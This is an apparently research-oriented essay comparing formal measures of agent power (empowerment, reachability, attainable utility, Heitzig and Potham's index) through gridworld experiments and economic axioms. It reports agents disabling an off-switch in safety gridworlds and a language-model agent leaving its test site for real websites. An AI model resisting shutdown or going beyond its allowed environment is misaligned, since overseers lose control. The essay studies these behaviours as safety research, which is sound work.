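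In Sushi, a belt carries a dish to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. In Vase, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent gets its reward for taking the vase off. The unsafe behaviour is to collect the reward and then put the vase back, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In Box, the shorter route pushes a box permanently into a corner. In the off-switch world, the agent must disable the switch to reach its goal before the episode ends.

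| Environment | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Only unreachability passes | All pass | All pass |
| Vase | All pass | Only undiscounted penalties on losses pass reliably | All pass |
| Box | Only unreachability fails | Only unreachability fails | Only unreachability fails |
| Off-switch | All pass | Relative reachability and attainable utility fail if they count only losses | Not tested |

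With every baseline in Box, the unreachability penalty failed and the other two penalties passed. Unreachability does not measure how much damage a move does.

In Sushi, the results depended on the baseline. With the starting state as baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0, because a person eating the dish counts as a departure from the start and the agent can prevent it. Unreachability passed only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always 1 and did not influence its choices. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

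The Vase failures come from combining the inaction baseline with discounting or with a penalty that counts gains. In the baseline world, the vase is already broken. An agent that has saved the vase can still reach the states with a broken vase by putting it back, but that would take time. With discounting, this delay counts as a loss, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. Without discounting there is no loss, but a penalty that counts gains still applies because the agent can now reach states with an intact vase. The agent with no penalty also did well, at 0.98, so passing this test shows only that a penalty doesn't create a new problem.

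The stepwise baseline passed wherever the measure allowed it to, but it has a weakness that none of these worlds tests. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a machine driving a car along a winding road. Doing nothing at any point would cause a crash, so the machine gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since that is compared with a crash.

The most important result for how the measures relate is that relative reachability and attainable utility rarely differed. With the same baseline, discounting and treatment of gains, they got the same result in every environment except Vase. There, with the inaction baseline, discounted attainable utility that counted only losses sometimes avoided offsetting, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to the learning process not having converged. The experiments are good evidence against unreachability, but they give no reason to prefer relative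 reachability or attainable utility over the other.

### Relative reachability against random goals

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) reported results that seem to favor attainable utility more clearly. Three of its five gridworlds were versions of Box, Vase and the off-switch world. The other two test whether an agent bumps into a person walking past, and whether it stops a pallet on its way to someone. The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions, with values between 0 and 1 for each state. The main agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

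Attainable utility preservation passed all five tests, and relative reachability failed two. But the two methods also differed in their baselines and in whether they penalized gains. The researchers therefore ran versions of their own method with one of these choices changed at a time:

| Method | Baseline | Penalizes | Off-switch | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | Stepwise inaction | All changes | Pass | Pass |
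| Same, with a different baseline | Inaction | All changes | Pass | Fail |
| Same, ignoring gains | Stepwise inaction | Losses only | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Losses only | Fail | Fail |

Each of the two changes reproduces one of relative reachability's failures, even though the auxiliary goals are still random reward functions. The table is therefore not evidence against reachability itself. Turner and colleagues likewise expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized all changes. Neither group reports running that combination in the off-switch world.

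The two groups' results conflict in one case. When the penalty measured changes in attainable utility relative to the starting state, the agent disabled the off-switch in Turner and colleagues' test but left it alone in Krakovna and colleagues'. The strength of the penalty probably explains the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tuned it separately for each environment, while Turner and colleagues used one default value and found that a higher value would have made the agent leave the switch alone.

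Delayed effects also matter here. At $\gamma = 0.996$, a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays switched on is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch at once, and 249 if it waits one step before doing so. The penalty is 1 when these two values are compared, but 250 when disabling the switch is compared with being shut down. This is why a version of the method that looked only one step ahead failed the off-switch test.

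As few as five random reward functions were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together. That would also explain why random goals and single-state goals give similar results in these worlds. An agent that wedges a box in a corner loses access to a large share of states, and the loss shows up in nearly any broad sample of goals.

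Neither group tested a penalty based on empowerment. Krakovna and colleagues had rejected it because it can miss a swap of one option for another. Turner and colleagues objected that empowerment depends too much on how a designer encodes the actions. This is only partly right. Renaming or duplicating actions leaves channel capacity unchanged, but splitting one action into two steps can change it if the horizon is a fixed number of steps.

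### Central states

Ji and colleagues computed discounted empowerment in small deterministic grids to illustrate their proof that empowered states are central in the geometry of occupancies. In an open 5-by-5 grid with $\gamma = 0.95$, the middle cell had the most empowerment, and an agent learned to go there when its reward was the empowerment of each state it visited. In an 8-by-8 grid with walls, the gaps in the walls had the most empowerment when $\gamma$ was 0.95. In a third grid, a key at the end of a hallway gave access to closed cells. The agent fetched the key and then carried it to the middle of the grid.

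These experiments compare empowerment with a cell's position on the map, not with another measure of power. In the open grid, total reachability is also higher for the middle cell (22.1) than for a corner (20.5). Ji and colleagues could easily have estimated average attainable utility too. To find the best set of policies for each starting cell, they drew 500 random reward functions and solved for the best occupancy under each. The average reward of those occupancies would have provided the estimate, but they report only empowerment for these grids.

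In the small worlds used to test the lower bound on attainable utility, both measures rose as actions became more reliable and as the agent could reach more outcomes with certainty. The dominance order guarantees that neither measure could fall, since each change leaves the agent able to do everything it could do before.

Studies of larger simulations usually use only one measure. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment from recorded behaviour. For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the estimate is highest at two corridor junctions and lower in dead ends and corners. For a robot arm, the estimate rises as the gripper takes hold of a block and falls once the block is in the air, because the gripper must then stay closed to keep control of the block. The paper checks these patterns against intuition.

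*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) comes closer to a comparison. It trains agents first on empowerment, then on reaching each possible goal cell of a deterministic grid. This tests whether the pre-training helps an agent learn, but not whether cells with more empowerment are better starting points for the average goal.

### A robot that opens doors

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested a robot that tries to increase a person's power without knowing the person's goal. A locked door separated the person from part of a gridworld, and every open cell was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then step out of the way.

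The result shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions from a measure of human power alone. It is not a reason to prefer that measure to the others. Opening the door lets the person reach more cells and takes none away, so total reachability, average attainable utility, and empowerment with a long enough horizon would all reward the same behaviour.

They do describe a case where their robot and an empowerment maximizer would behave differently, but it comes from a calculation, not a simulation. A robot can offer a person any number $k$ of options, each of which fulfils a different goal. The person is Boltzmann-rational and makes more mistakes as the list grows. With their exponent $\zeta$, the robot does best to offer about

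$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

options, where $\beta$ is the person's rationality. For $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$ this is 19, and the person then picks the intended option 53% of the time. Heitzig and Potham say that an empowerment maximizer would offer as many options as possible.

As with requests for confirmation, this depends on where the mistakes enter the model. If they are noise between the person's intention and the outcome, channel capacity also peaks as the number of options grows. For $\beta = 3$, it reaches a maximum of 1.45 bits at nine options and falls to 1.28 bits at 19. An empowerment maximizer with this model would offer fewer options than Heitzig and Potham's robot.

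### Agents that use language models

The largest recent test compares agents instead of states. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actual actions carry about later states, and compared it with the agent's average reward over many goals. They got the idea from the theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, but that theorem fails in the two-room world, so support for the idea has to come from the experiments.

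In a text version of a gridworld and in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, agents with more effective empowerment generally received more reward. When the researchers stopped asking the models to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

Song and colleagues tested four models on four kinds of site in WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. On three of them, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, though four models are very few for a correlation. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear relationship, possibly because the tasks required reasoning about prices and all the models could already navigate the site. Across all four sites, the correlation was only 0.39.

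The exceptions fit the differences between the measures. One model did badly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high empowerment, because in 40% of its attempts it left the test site for real websites. This gave it influence over what it saw next, but not over anything the task rewarded. In simulated customer service for a shop, where all three models tested passed at most 7% of the tasks, the smaller models had more empowerment than the larger ones. The smaller models invented invalid commands, and the error messages varied with the command. An observer could therefore infer much about the action from the reply, even though the differences between replies didn't matter to the task.

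Effective empowerment is calculated from the actions an agent happens to take rather than the most informative ones, and average reward is what the agent earned rather than the most it could have earned, so neither is exactly one of the measures of power. A weak model in a rich environment scores low on both, so some of the correlation may reflect skill. That part is little evidence of whether the two measures would rank situations alike for a single agent.

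### The missing test

No published study appears to rank the same noisy states by all three measures. The closest is Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' test on random menus, which did not include average attainable utility. The gridworlds are mostly small and deterministic, and many of their comparisons are between one agent and another that has all the same options plus more. Theory already predicts that the measures will agree in such comparisons, so finding that they do adds little.

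A patch of ice would be enough to turn an ordinary gridworld into a better test. Put the ice on a cell in the middle, where the agent can stay or move in four directions. Each choice works with probability $p$, and otherwise one of the other four results follows at random. Compare this cell with a corner on firm ground, where the agent has three sure outcomes. Over a single step, with independent uniform rewards and no discounting, the measures prefer these cells:

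| Chance that a move on the ice works | Total reachability | Average attainable utility | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | Corner | Corner | Corner |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | Middle | Corner | Corner |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | Middle | Middle | Corner |
| Above 0.89 | Middle | Middle | Middle |

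## Axioms that single out a formula

A patch of ice would show where the measures disagree, but not which is right. Economists have approached a similar question by writing down axioms, conditions that a sensible ranking of menus (sets of options) should meet, and proving which formulas meet them. Of the three systems of axioms relevant to measures of power, one leads to counting options, another to average attainable utility, and the third to a formula that gives higher scores for more reliable control.

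### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked when one menu of sure outcomes offers more freedom than another. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, set out their three axioms:

- No-choice indifference: any two menus with a single option tie.
- Expansion: a menu of two options is better than a menu with only one of them.
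- Common additions: adding the same new option to two menus never changes how they compare.

If the ranking is also transitive, these axioms leave only one possibility, which is to rank menus by their number of options.

The proof builds larger menus from single options. Option 1 alone ties with option 3 alone, so adding option 2 to each gives a tie between {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Option 2 alone ties with option 4 alone, so adding option 3 to each gives a tie between {2, 3} and {3, 4}. So {1, 2} ties with {3, 4}, and the same steps work for any two menus of equal size. A larger menu ranks above a smaller one because {1, 2} ranks above {1}, and adding the same options to both menus preserves that order.

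Empowerment, total reachability and average attainable utility under independent uniform rewards all rise with the number of sure outcomes, so all three satisfy the axioms. Barberà and colleagues also describe an index by the philosopher Hillel Steiner, which divides the number of actions a person is free to take by the number of actions on a given list. This index is the same as average reachability, and it likewise depends on what the list contains.

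Counting options doesn't work when there are infinitely many. Pattanaik and Xu later gave axioms for regions of space, and ranking regions by volume satisfies them. Empowerment also ranks regions by volume when a little noise, equal everywhere, blurs the outcome, because it is then close to the logarithm of the volume minus a constant.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". The standard objection is that it gives a nearly identical option as much weight as a very different one. Someone who can take a train or a blue bus seems to have more freedom than someone who can take a blue bus or a red one, but each has two options. The problem lies in the common additions axiom, because even if the train alone ties with the blue bus alone, adding a red bus adds more to the train passenger's freedom.

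Average attainable utility can allow for this through the goal distribution. If both buses always have the same reward, uniform and independent of the train's, a choice between the train and a bus is worth 2/3 and a choice between the two buses is worth 1/2. Empowerment and reachability give the two pairs equal scores unless the sensor or the list of states treats the buses as one outcome. With any of the measures, someone has to decide that the colour of a bus doesn't matter.

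The economist Amartya Sen objected to no-choice indifference instead. Suppose one person must walk home and another must hop home on one leg. Sen thought it absurd to say that they have equal effective freedom, since both would rather walk. Oberman's objection that POWER counts luck implies the opposite, that the two should score equally because neither has a choice.

Barberà and colleagues report a result by Jones and Sugden that shows how hard it is to satisfy both intuitions. Jones and Sugden keep no-choice indifference and add two axioms about what reasonable people might prefer. A new option adds freedom if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything already on the menu, and otherwise it adds nothing. If every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping, then a menu of both beats hopping alone but ties with walking alone. This is a contradiction, because walking alone ties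 with hopping alone under no-choice indifference.

At least one measure violates each of these axioms. Average attainable utility ranks walking alone above hopping alone if the distribution includes only reasonable people's goals. Empowerment counts hopping, the useless option, so it gives the menu of both 1 bit and either option alone 0 bits. In another paper, Pattanaik and Xu count only the options that some reasonable person would rank best. The menu of both then scores 1, the same as hopping alone, even though it adds walking.

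James Foster's proposal, which Barberà and colleagues also describe, compares menus without a numerical measure. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if, under every preference on a reference list, its best option is at least as good as the other's. When outcomes are certain, this is the dominance order with fewer goals, so it can rank more pairs. For example, it ranks walking above hopping, while the full dominance order leaves them unranked.

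### Averaging over goals

In 1979, the economist David Kreps studied why people like to keep their options open. Barberà and colleagues state the two axioms that Kreps imposes on a complete and transitive ranking of menus:

- Monotonicity: a menu is at least as good as any menu it contains.
- Indifference independence: if adding some options to a menu makes no difference, adding them still makes no difference after the menu has grown in other ways.

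Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when it has the form

$$V(x) = \sum_s p(s) \max_{b \in x} u(b,s),$$

where $s$ is a possible future taste, $p(s)$ is its probability and $u(b,s)$ is the value of option $b$ to someone with that taste. If we treat each taste as a goal, this is average attainable utility.

The theorem gives little reason to prefer attainable utility over the other measures, because its axioms are weak. Counting options satisfies them, so the rankings of sure outcomes by empowerment and reachability also have this form. The theorem also doesn't settle what the tastes mean, because Barberà and Grodal showed that many of the same rankings fit a person who is certain of their tastes but unsure which options will still be available. If all options are equally good and each survives with probability 1/2, a menu of $k$ options has at least one option left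 with probability $1 - 2^{-k}$, which again rises with the count.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) point out in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* that even a simple ranking is compatible with very different sets of goals. In an example like theirs, there are three dishes and a longer menu is always better. This ranking could come from someone who is equally likely to want each dish and won't care about the other two. It could also come from someone with three equally likely tastes that each rank all the dishes: fish over soup over pasta, pasta over fish over soup, and soup over pasta over fish. If the dishes in each ranking are worth 2, 1 and 0, the values of the best available dish under each taste sum to 3 for a menu of one dish, 5 for two and 6 for all three.

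Dekel and colleagues separate such cases by letting menus contain lotteries, which makes them the same as the menus of levers in the worked cases. Suppose a diner can have fish for certain or a coin toss between pasta and soup, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between fish and pasta. If each taste wants only one dish, the sum stays at 2. With the complete preferences, the sum rises from 4.5 to 5 because someone who likes pasta best and fish second now has a better option. Total reachability corresponds to the tastes that want only one dish, which is why it did not change when the fourth lever, the one that never gave C, was added.

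With lotteries, the axioms become much more restrictive. They use mixtures of menus. To use a mixture, the agent picks one lever from each of two menus, and a coin, fair or weighted, then decides which pick takes effect. The axioms are:

- Weak order: the ranking compares every pair of menus and is transitive.
- Continuity: if one menu is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and some other mixture is worse.
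- Monotonicity: adding levers never makes a menu worse.
- Independence: if one menu is better than another, mixing both with the same third menu in the same proportions leaves it better.

The four axioms above come from *Supplement to “Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space”* (2007), which proves that a ranking satisfies them exactly when it is average attainable utility for some weighting of goals. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) also assumed that at least one pair of menus doesn't tie, and it used a different continuity axiom. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) showed in a corrigendum that this continuity axiom was too weak.

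The proof uses the geometric picture, in which attainable utility is how far the menu's set of outcome distributions extends in a goal's direction. In every direction, a half-and-half mixture of two menus extends as far as the average of the two menus' extents. Independence therefore makes the score linear in the extents. Monotonicity rules out negative weights, so the score is a weighted average of the extents over directions.

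This makes the set of goals essentially unique, but not their probabilities. Making a goal twice as likely and half as important leaves its contribution unchanged, so the ranking determines only the product of likelihood and stakes. A designer would have to supply that product for the doctor and the decorator.

Dekel and colleagues defend independence by comparing choices made before and after a coin toss. If the coin decides which menu the agent gets, the two gambles in the axiom differ only when it selects the first or second menu, so only that difference should matter. Whether the agent chooses levers before or after the toss shouldn't matter either, because an agent that knows its goal would make the same choices.

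Empowerment violates independence, and not only by breaking ties, as it did with the three menus in the impossibility argument. The menu $[0, 0.3]$, on which the probability of B can be anything from 0 to 0.3, has more empowerment than $[0.3, 0.7]$. Now mix each equally with a dead end that always gives B:

| Menu | Empowerment before mixing (bits) | Empowerment after mixing (bits) |
|---|---|---|
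| $[0, 0.3]$ | 0.177 | 0.017 |
| $[0.3, 0.7]$ | 0.119 | 0.039 |

The ranking reverses, even though both menus now have the same chance of losing their effect. Before mixing, the menu $[0, 0.3]$ had an advantage because one of its levers never gave B, so B was strong evidence that the agent had pulled the other lever. The dead end removes that advantage because it produces B half the time whatever the agent does.

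The ranking reverses only because the sensor hides the result of the coin toss. If the sensor also reported the result, both scores would halve, to 0.089 and 0.060 bits, and the ranking would stay the same. Learning the result after choosing doesn't help an agent pursue a goal, but it greatly helps an observer infer what the agent chose.

With lotteries, empowerment also violates Kreps's indifference independence. Adding a lever that tosses between A and B to the three levers with a hit rate of 0.8 left empowerment at 0.66 bits. But if a lever that always gives C is added first, empowerment is 0.988 bits. Adding the toss between A and B then raises it to 1 bit, because an observer can always tell from the outcome whether the toss or the lever that always gives C was used.

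This rules out not only a weighted average but also any measure that strictly rises whenever attainable utility rises for some of its goals and falls for none. If adding a lever leaves such a measure unchanged, the lever helps with none of those goals, and it still won't help after the menu has grown. But a lever that leaves empowerment unchanged can raise it once the menu has grown, so empowerment isn't a measure of this kind for any choice of goals.

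### Rewarding reliable control

Heitzig and Potham begin with a person's capabilities, the discounted probabilities that the person attains each of their possible goals. At least one capability must be positive. Their seven axioms determine how to combine the capabilities into one number:

- Neutrality (I1): only the list of capabilities matters, not which goal has which capability.
- Responsiveness (I2): power varies continuously with each capability and rises strictly when any of them rises.
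- Separability (I3): if a goal has the same capability in two situations, its value doesn't affect which situation ranks higher.
- Unreachable goals (I4): adding a goal with capability 0 leaves power unchanged.
- Reliability (I5): moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Delay (I6): multiplying every capability by the same factor below 1 doesn't change how situations rank.
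- Composition (I7): if a person acts in two worlds that don't affect each other, and each goal combines a goal from one world with a goal from the other, the person's power is the sum of the powers in the two worlds.

Heitzig and Potham's "independence" axiom, I3, concerns goals that two situations share, whereas the independence axiom of Dekel and colleagues concerns chances that two situations share.

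Separability and responsiveness let us score each goal on its own and add the scores. Neutrality makes the scoring function $f$ the same for every goal, and the axiom about unreachable goals sets $f(0) = 0$. So power is some increasing function $F$ of $\sum_g f(C^g)$, where $C^g$ is the capability for goal $g$.

Reliability then makes $f$ strictly convex, so it rises more steeply at higher capabilities. If a person's chances of achieving two goals change from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.7, the gain in $f$ from 0.6 to 0.7 must exceed the loss from 0.4 to 0.3.

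The delay axiom restricts $f$ to positive powers, negative powers and logarithms. Capability can be 0, where negative powers and logarithms are undefined, so $f$ must be a positive power. Convexity makes its exponent $\zeta$ greater than 1.

Finally, in two separate worlds, the capability for a combined goal is the product of the two capabilities. The sum of powers for the combined world is therefore the product of the two worlds' sums, and composition requires $F$ to turn this product into a sum. Only a logarithm does so, which gives

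$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C^g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1,$$

with the unit chosen so that two sure options are worth 1 bit. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham had used the same logarithm but called the choice "somewhat arbitrary". The composition axiom supplies the missing argument.

The six axioms other than reliability allow any positive exponent. When $\zeta = 1$ and each goal contains a single outcome, a perfect chooser's score is the logarithm of total reachability. This logarithm therefore satisfies every axiom except reliability.

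The axioms don't determine how far above 1 the exponent $\zeta$ should be. Heitzig and Potham's main argument for $\zeta = 2$ compares two extremes with $k$ possible outcomes. A person who can bring about any outcome with certainty scores $\log_2 k$ bits. If all $k$ outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, the score is $\log_2(k \cdot k^{-\zeta}) = (1-\zeta)\log_2 k$. They interpret the second case as nature having all the power and the person none, and propose that its score should be as far below zero as the first score is above it, which requires $\zeta = 2$. They add that $\zeta = 2$ simplifies the formula for reduced empowerment, for which their measure is an upper bound, and connects the measure to collision entropy, another measure of uncertainty.

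These arguments rest on symmetry and convenience. The symmetry also requires negative scores, which can't occur if the present state counts as a goal the person has already attained, as Heitzig and Potham require elsewhere. The exponent matters for noisy menus. With 1,024 targets and a hit rate of 0.2, the score is 5.36 bits at $\zeta = 2$, compared with 1 bit for the sure pair. Above $\zeta = 3.88$, the sure pair scores higher.

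Under the formula, a choice between two sure outcomes scores $\log_2(1+1) = 1$ bit for any exponent $\zeta$. The menu of two coin tosses scores $2 - \zeta$ bits. At $\zeta = 2$ this is 0, the same score as having one sure outcome and no choice.

The composition axiom explains why the two coin tosses score one bit less than the sure pair. They are equivalent to the sure pair plus an unrelated coin that the person can't influence. The sure pair contributes 1 bit, and the coin contributes $\log_2(1/4 + 1/4) = -1$ bit. Ten such coins would contribute −10 bits, even if nobody cared how they landed. Average attainable utility with a separate reward for every combined outcome also falls when we add an irrelevant coin, but never below 0.5.

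Broader goals reduce the problem. Suppose the goals include "A or B" and "C or D" as well as the four single outcomes. One sure outcome scores 1 bit, a choice between the two coin tosses scores 1.58 bits, and a sure choice between A and C scores 2 bits. Choosing between tosses now counts for more than having no choice, though still for less than choosing between sure outcomes. As with the two buses, a designer has to know which distinctions matter.

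### When more options reduce power

For a perfect chooser, Heitzig and Potham's measure never falls when a menu gains options. For someone who makes mistakes it can, which is why their robot offers a limited menu. If each of $k$ options fulfils a different goal, and a person with rationality $\beta$ picks the intended one with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, the person's power is

$$\log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}.$$

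Adding an option increases the first term but makes every goal harder to attain. The two effects balance when $1/k = \zeta/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, which gives the robot's menu size, $k = (e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$. At $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, a person's power is 1.60 bits with four options, peaks at 2.40 bits with 19, and falls to 1.51 bits with 100, slightly less than with four.

The limit depends on the reliability axiom as well as on the mistakes. At $\zeta = 1$ there is no best number of options, because power keeps rising towards 4.33 bits as options are added, even though the chance of picking the right one falls towards zero. Someone who thinks a hundred confusing options are worse than four clear ones has a reason to accept the reliability axiom, at least for people who choose imperfectly.

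### Three axioms that conflict

Independence, neutrality and reliability can't all hold if the goals are single outcomes. Neutrality makes a sure choice between A and C tie with a sure choice between B and D. Independence then makes an equal mixture of these two menus tie with either of them. In the mixture, the agent picks one outcome from each menu and a coin decides which it gets, so its best chance of getting any one of the four outcomes is 1/2. Those best chances are the same if the agent instead chooses between two coin tosses, one between A and B and the other between C and D. Neutrality therefore makes the choice between tosses tie with the mixture, and so with the sure choice between A and C, but reliability requires the sure choice to rank higher.

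Total reachability avoids the conflict because it does not satisfy reliability. Heitzig and Potham's measure does not satisfy independence, and they note that it resembles theories of choice that depart from expected utility by transforming probabilities. Average attainable utility under independent uniform rewards does not satisfy neutrality. It is 0.667 for the mixture and 0.617 for the two coin tosses, because an agent that wants A can still choose the better of B and D in the mixture, while in the two coin tosses, choosing the lever for A also means accepting a chance of B.

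Empowerment is 1 bit for all these menus, but it violates neutrality for others. In one such menu, each of four levers hits its own target with probability 0.5 and otherwise hits one of the other three with equal probability. The best chance of reaching each target is 0.5, the same as with the two coin tosses, but empowerment is only 0.21 bits because the levers' outcomes overlap.

In the table, average attainable utility uses independent uniform rewards, and Heitzig and Potham's measure uses $\zeta = 2$, single-outcome goals and a perfect chooser. When every choice leads to a certain outcome, all four measures rank situations by the number of outcomes available, so their rankings can differ only when chance is involved.

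| Axiom | Empowerment | Total reachability | Average attainable utility | Heitzig and Potham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menus with one lever tie, even if its result is random | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding levers never lowers the score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A useless addition stays useless as the menu grows | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neutrality between single outcomes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
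| Two sure outcomes beat two coin tosses | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scores add across separate worlds | Yes | Yes, as a logarithm | No | Yes |

Independence separates empowerment from total reachability and from average attainable utility, and it separates average attainable utility from Heitzig and Potham's measure. Neutrality separates total reachability from average attainable utility, and empowerment from Heitzig and Potham's measure. Reliability separates total reachability from Heitzig and Potham's measure.

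## Whether one measure can be the right one

None of the measures satisfies every axiom in the table, and some of the axioms contradict each other. Anyone who thinks a single measure is correct has to argue from what power is, or from what a measure of power should do.

### The ability to achieve goals

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Measuring this requires a number for how well an agent can achieve one goal, and optimal value is an obvious candidate. Averaging optimal value over goals then covers the range. This is an advantage over empowerment, whose unit, the bit, has no direct connection with success.

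The difficulty is the word "range", because the definition doesn't specify how common each kind of goal is. Suppose the wealthy but housebound person could achieve 90% of what they want when a goal requires money and 20% when it requires travel, while the poor but mobile person could achieve 60% and 80%. The wealthy person has the higher average only if more than two-thirds of goals require money. The theorem about most permuted goal distributions avoids the need to choose that proportion only when one person's options contain a copy of the other's.

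One reply is to use the goals that people have. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving a list of possible human goals from large language models, which would require no data about any particular person. The choice would be less arbitrary, but the scores would depend on what people in general want. If most people lost interest in travel, the housebound person would score as the more powerful of the two without being able to do anything new.

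### Control without goals

Salge and colleagues begin by observing that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. They explain this as a preference for being prepared, and offer empowerment as a way to measure preparedness. An agent can compute it from the local effects of its own actions, without being given a task. It also applies to any agent whose actions change what it observes, so the same formula covers money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's social status and the sugar around a bacterium.

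This universality depends on the sensor. For example, someone with \$10 who can spend any whole number of dollars has 11 possible balances, or 3.46 bits. If we count in cents, the same person has 1,001 possible balances, or 9.97 bits, which is the same score as someone with \$1,000 who counts in dollars. Scores in bits are therefore comparable between agents only if someone has first made their sensors comparable.

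Salge and colleagues acknowledge such choices and suggest using them. For example, a designer can make an agent concentrate on changing its location by computing empowerment with a location sensor alone. The sensor then has much the same role as a goal. They also warn that too much ability makes the measure useless, because all states get the same score if the horizon is too long, as in the maze, or if the agent's sensors record every action it has taken. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" and leave open how to choose the right limits.

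Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment lacks a clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, which they consider a key aspect of power. They are right that no fixed set of goals provides one, since no goal distribution reproduces empowerment's ranking of menus, even with only two outcomes. But Salge and colleagues propose empowerment as a stand-in for an animal's long-term fitness, which the animal can't calculate. A stand-in can be useful without being a definition if it leads to good decisions often enough. Salge and colleagues describe their hypotheses as unproven and note that an agent maximizing empowerment will not seek out a goal state where empowerment is low.

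Heitzig and Potham expect that their own measure also misses subtle and possibly important aspects of power. For this reason, their robot takes higher-scoring actions more often instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

### Oberman's four requirements

Oberman starts from a practical problem, which is to measure how much control a person loses to an adviser they are free to ignore. A measure for this purpose has to meet four requirements:

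- No prior: it doesn't depend on a probability distribution over goals.
- Steering: it tracks the ability to make outcomes different, not how good the available outcomes happen to be.
- Calibration: an adviser whose messages have no effect scores exactly 0, and an adviser whom the person always obeys scores the same as an agent acting directly.
- Loss: subtracting scores gives the gap between what the person could attain at the start and what they attain later.

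Oberman concludes that POWER fails the first two requirements and empowerment passes those two but fails the last. The dominance order passes every requirement that can be expressed in its terms, but it can't quantify the loss because it leaves many pairs unranked.

The verdict on POWER is correct for the formula as it stands, though subtracting the value of a fixed default policy would remove the luck. Empowerment needs no prior over goals, but it does depend on hidden choices, such as what the sensor records. In Oberman's main example, a person repeatedly chooses between a valuable task and an easy alternative, and would always choose the valuable task if left alone. This world has only one state, so a sensor that reports only the state gives the adviser 0 bits of empowerment, even if the person obeys every message. Oberman's measure of the adviser's power would have the same problem if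 it didn't record the person's actions as well as states.

Oberman gives no verdict on the calibration requirement, but empowerment passes it if the sensor also reports actions. An adviser who can recommend either task, and whose advice the person follows in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of decisions, can make the easy task happen with any probability from 0 to $\varepsilon$. The empowerment of this menu, $[0, \varepsilon]$, rises from 0 bits when the person ignores the advice to 1 bit when they always follow it. Oberman is right about the last requirement, because a loss measured in bits doesn't show whether the lost decisions mattered to the person.

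For these reasons Oberman uses two measures. The adviser's power is the largest displacement from the person's default behaviour, as a total variation distance, which is $\varepsilon$ in the example. The person's power is the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser says,

$$W_u(s,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma} V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(s,\varepsilon),$$

where $\pi$ is the person's policy, $\sigma$ is the adviser's and $u$ is the person's utility function. If the valuable task is worth 1 and the easy one 0, the guarantee is $1-\varepsilon$ per decision.

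Neither attainable value nor displacement would correctly measure both the adviser's power and the person's loss of power. Attainable value would credit an adviser who has no influence with everything the person achieves alone. Displacement would show no loss for a person whose adviser always recommends the valuable task. If that person follows the advice 40% of the time, they still do the valuable task every time, but they could be sure of doing it only 60% of the time if the adviser turned hostile. Oberman counts this as lost power, following the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does.

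Oberman says that both measures meet the no-prior and steering requirements, but this is doubtful for the person's measure. With a single utility function and no adviser, the guaranteed value is attainable utility with all the probability on one goal. The prisoner whose cell always has a reward of 0.9 therefore scores 0.9 per step, as with POWER. Keeping the guaranteed values for every possible utility function removes the need to choose a single goal, but the measure is then only a partial order again.

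Subtracting scores cancels luck only if the luck stays the same. Suppose a shopkeeper earns 1 a day until a storm closes the shop forever, and the chance of a storm is 10% each day. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the open shop is worth 5.26. After ten days it has closed with probability 0.65, so Oberman's index of disempowerment averages 3.43, even though the adviser has had no influence. The index compares the present with the starting state, the baseline that caused the failures in the Sushi test. Comparing the present with where the shopkeeper would have been on the same day without the adviser would give 0.

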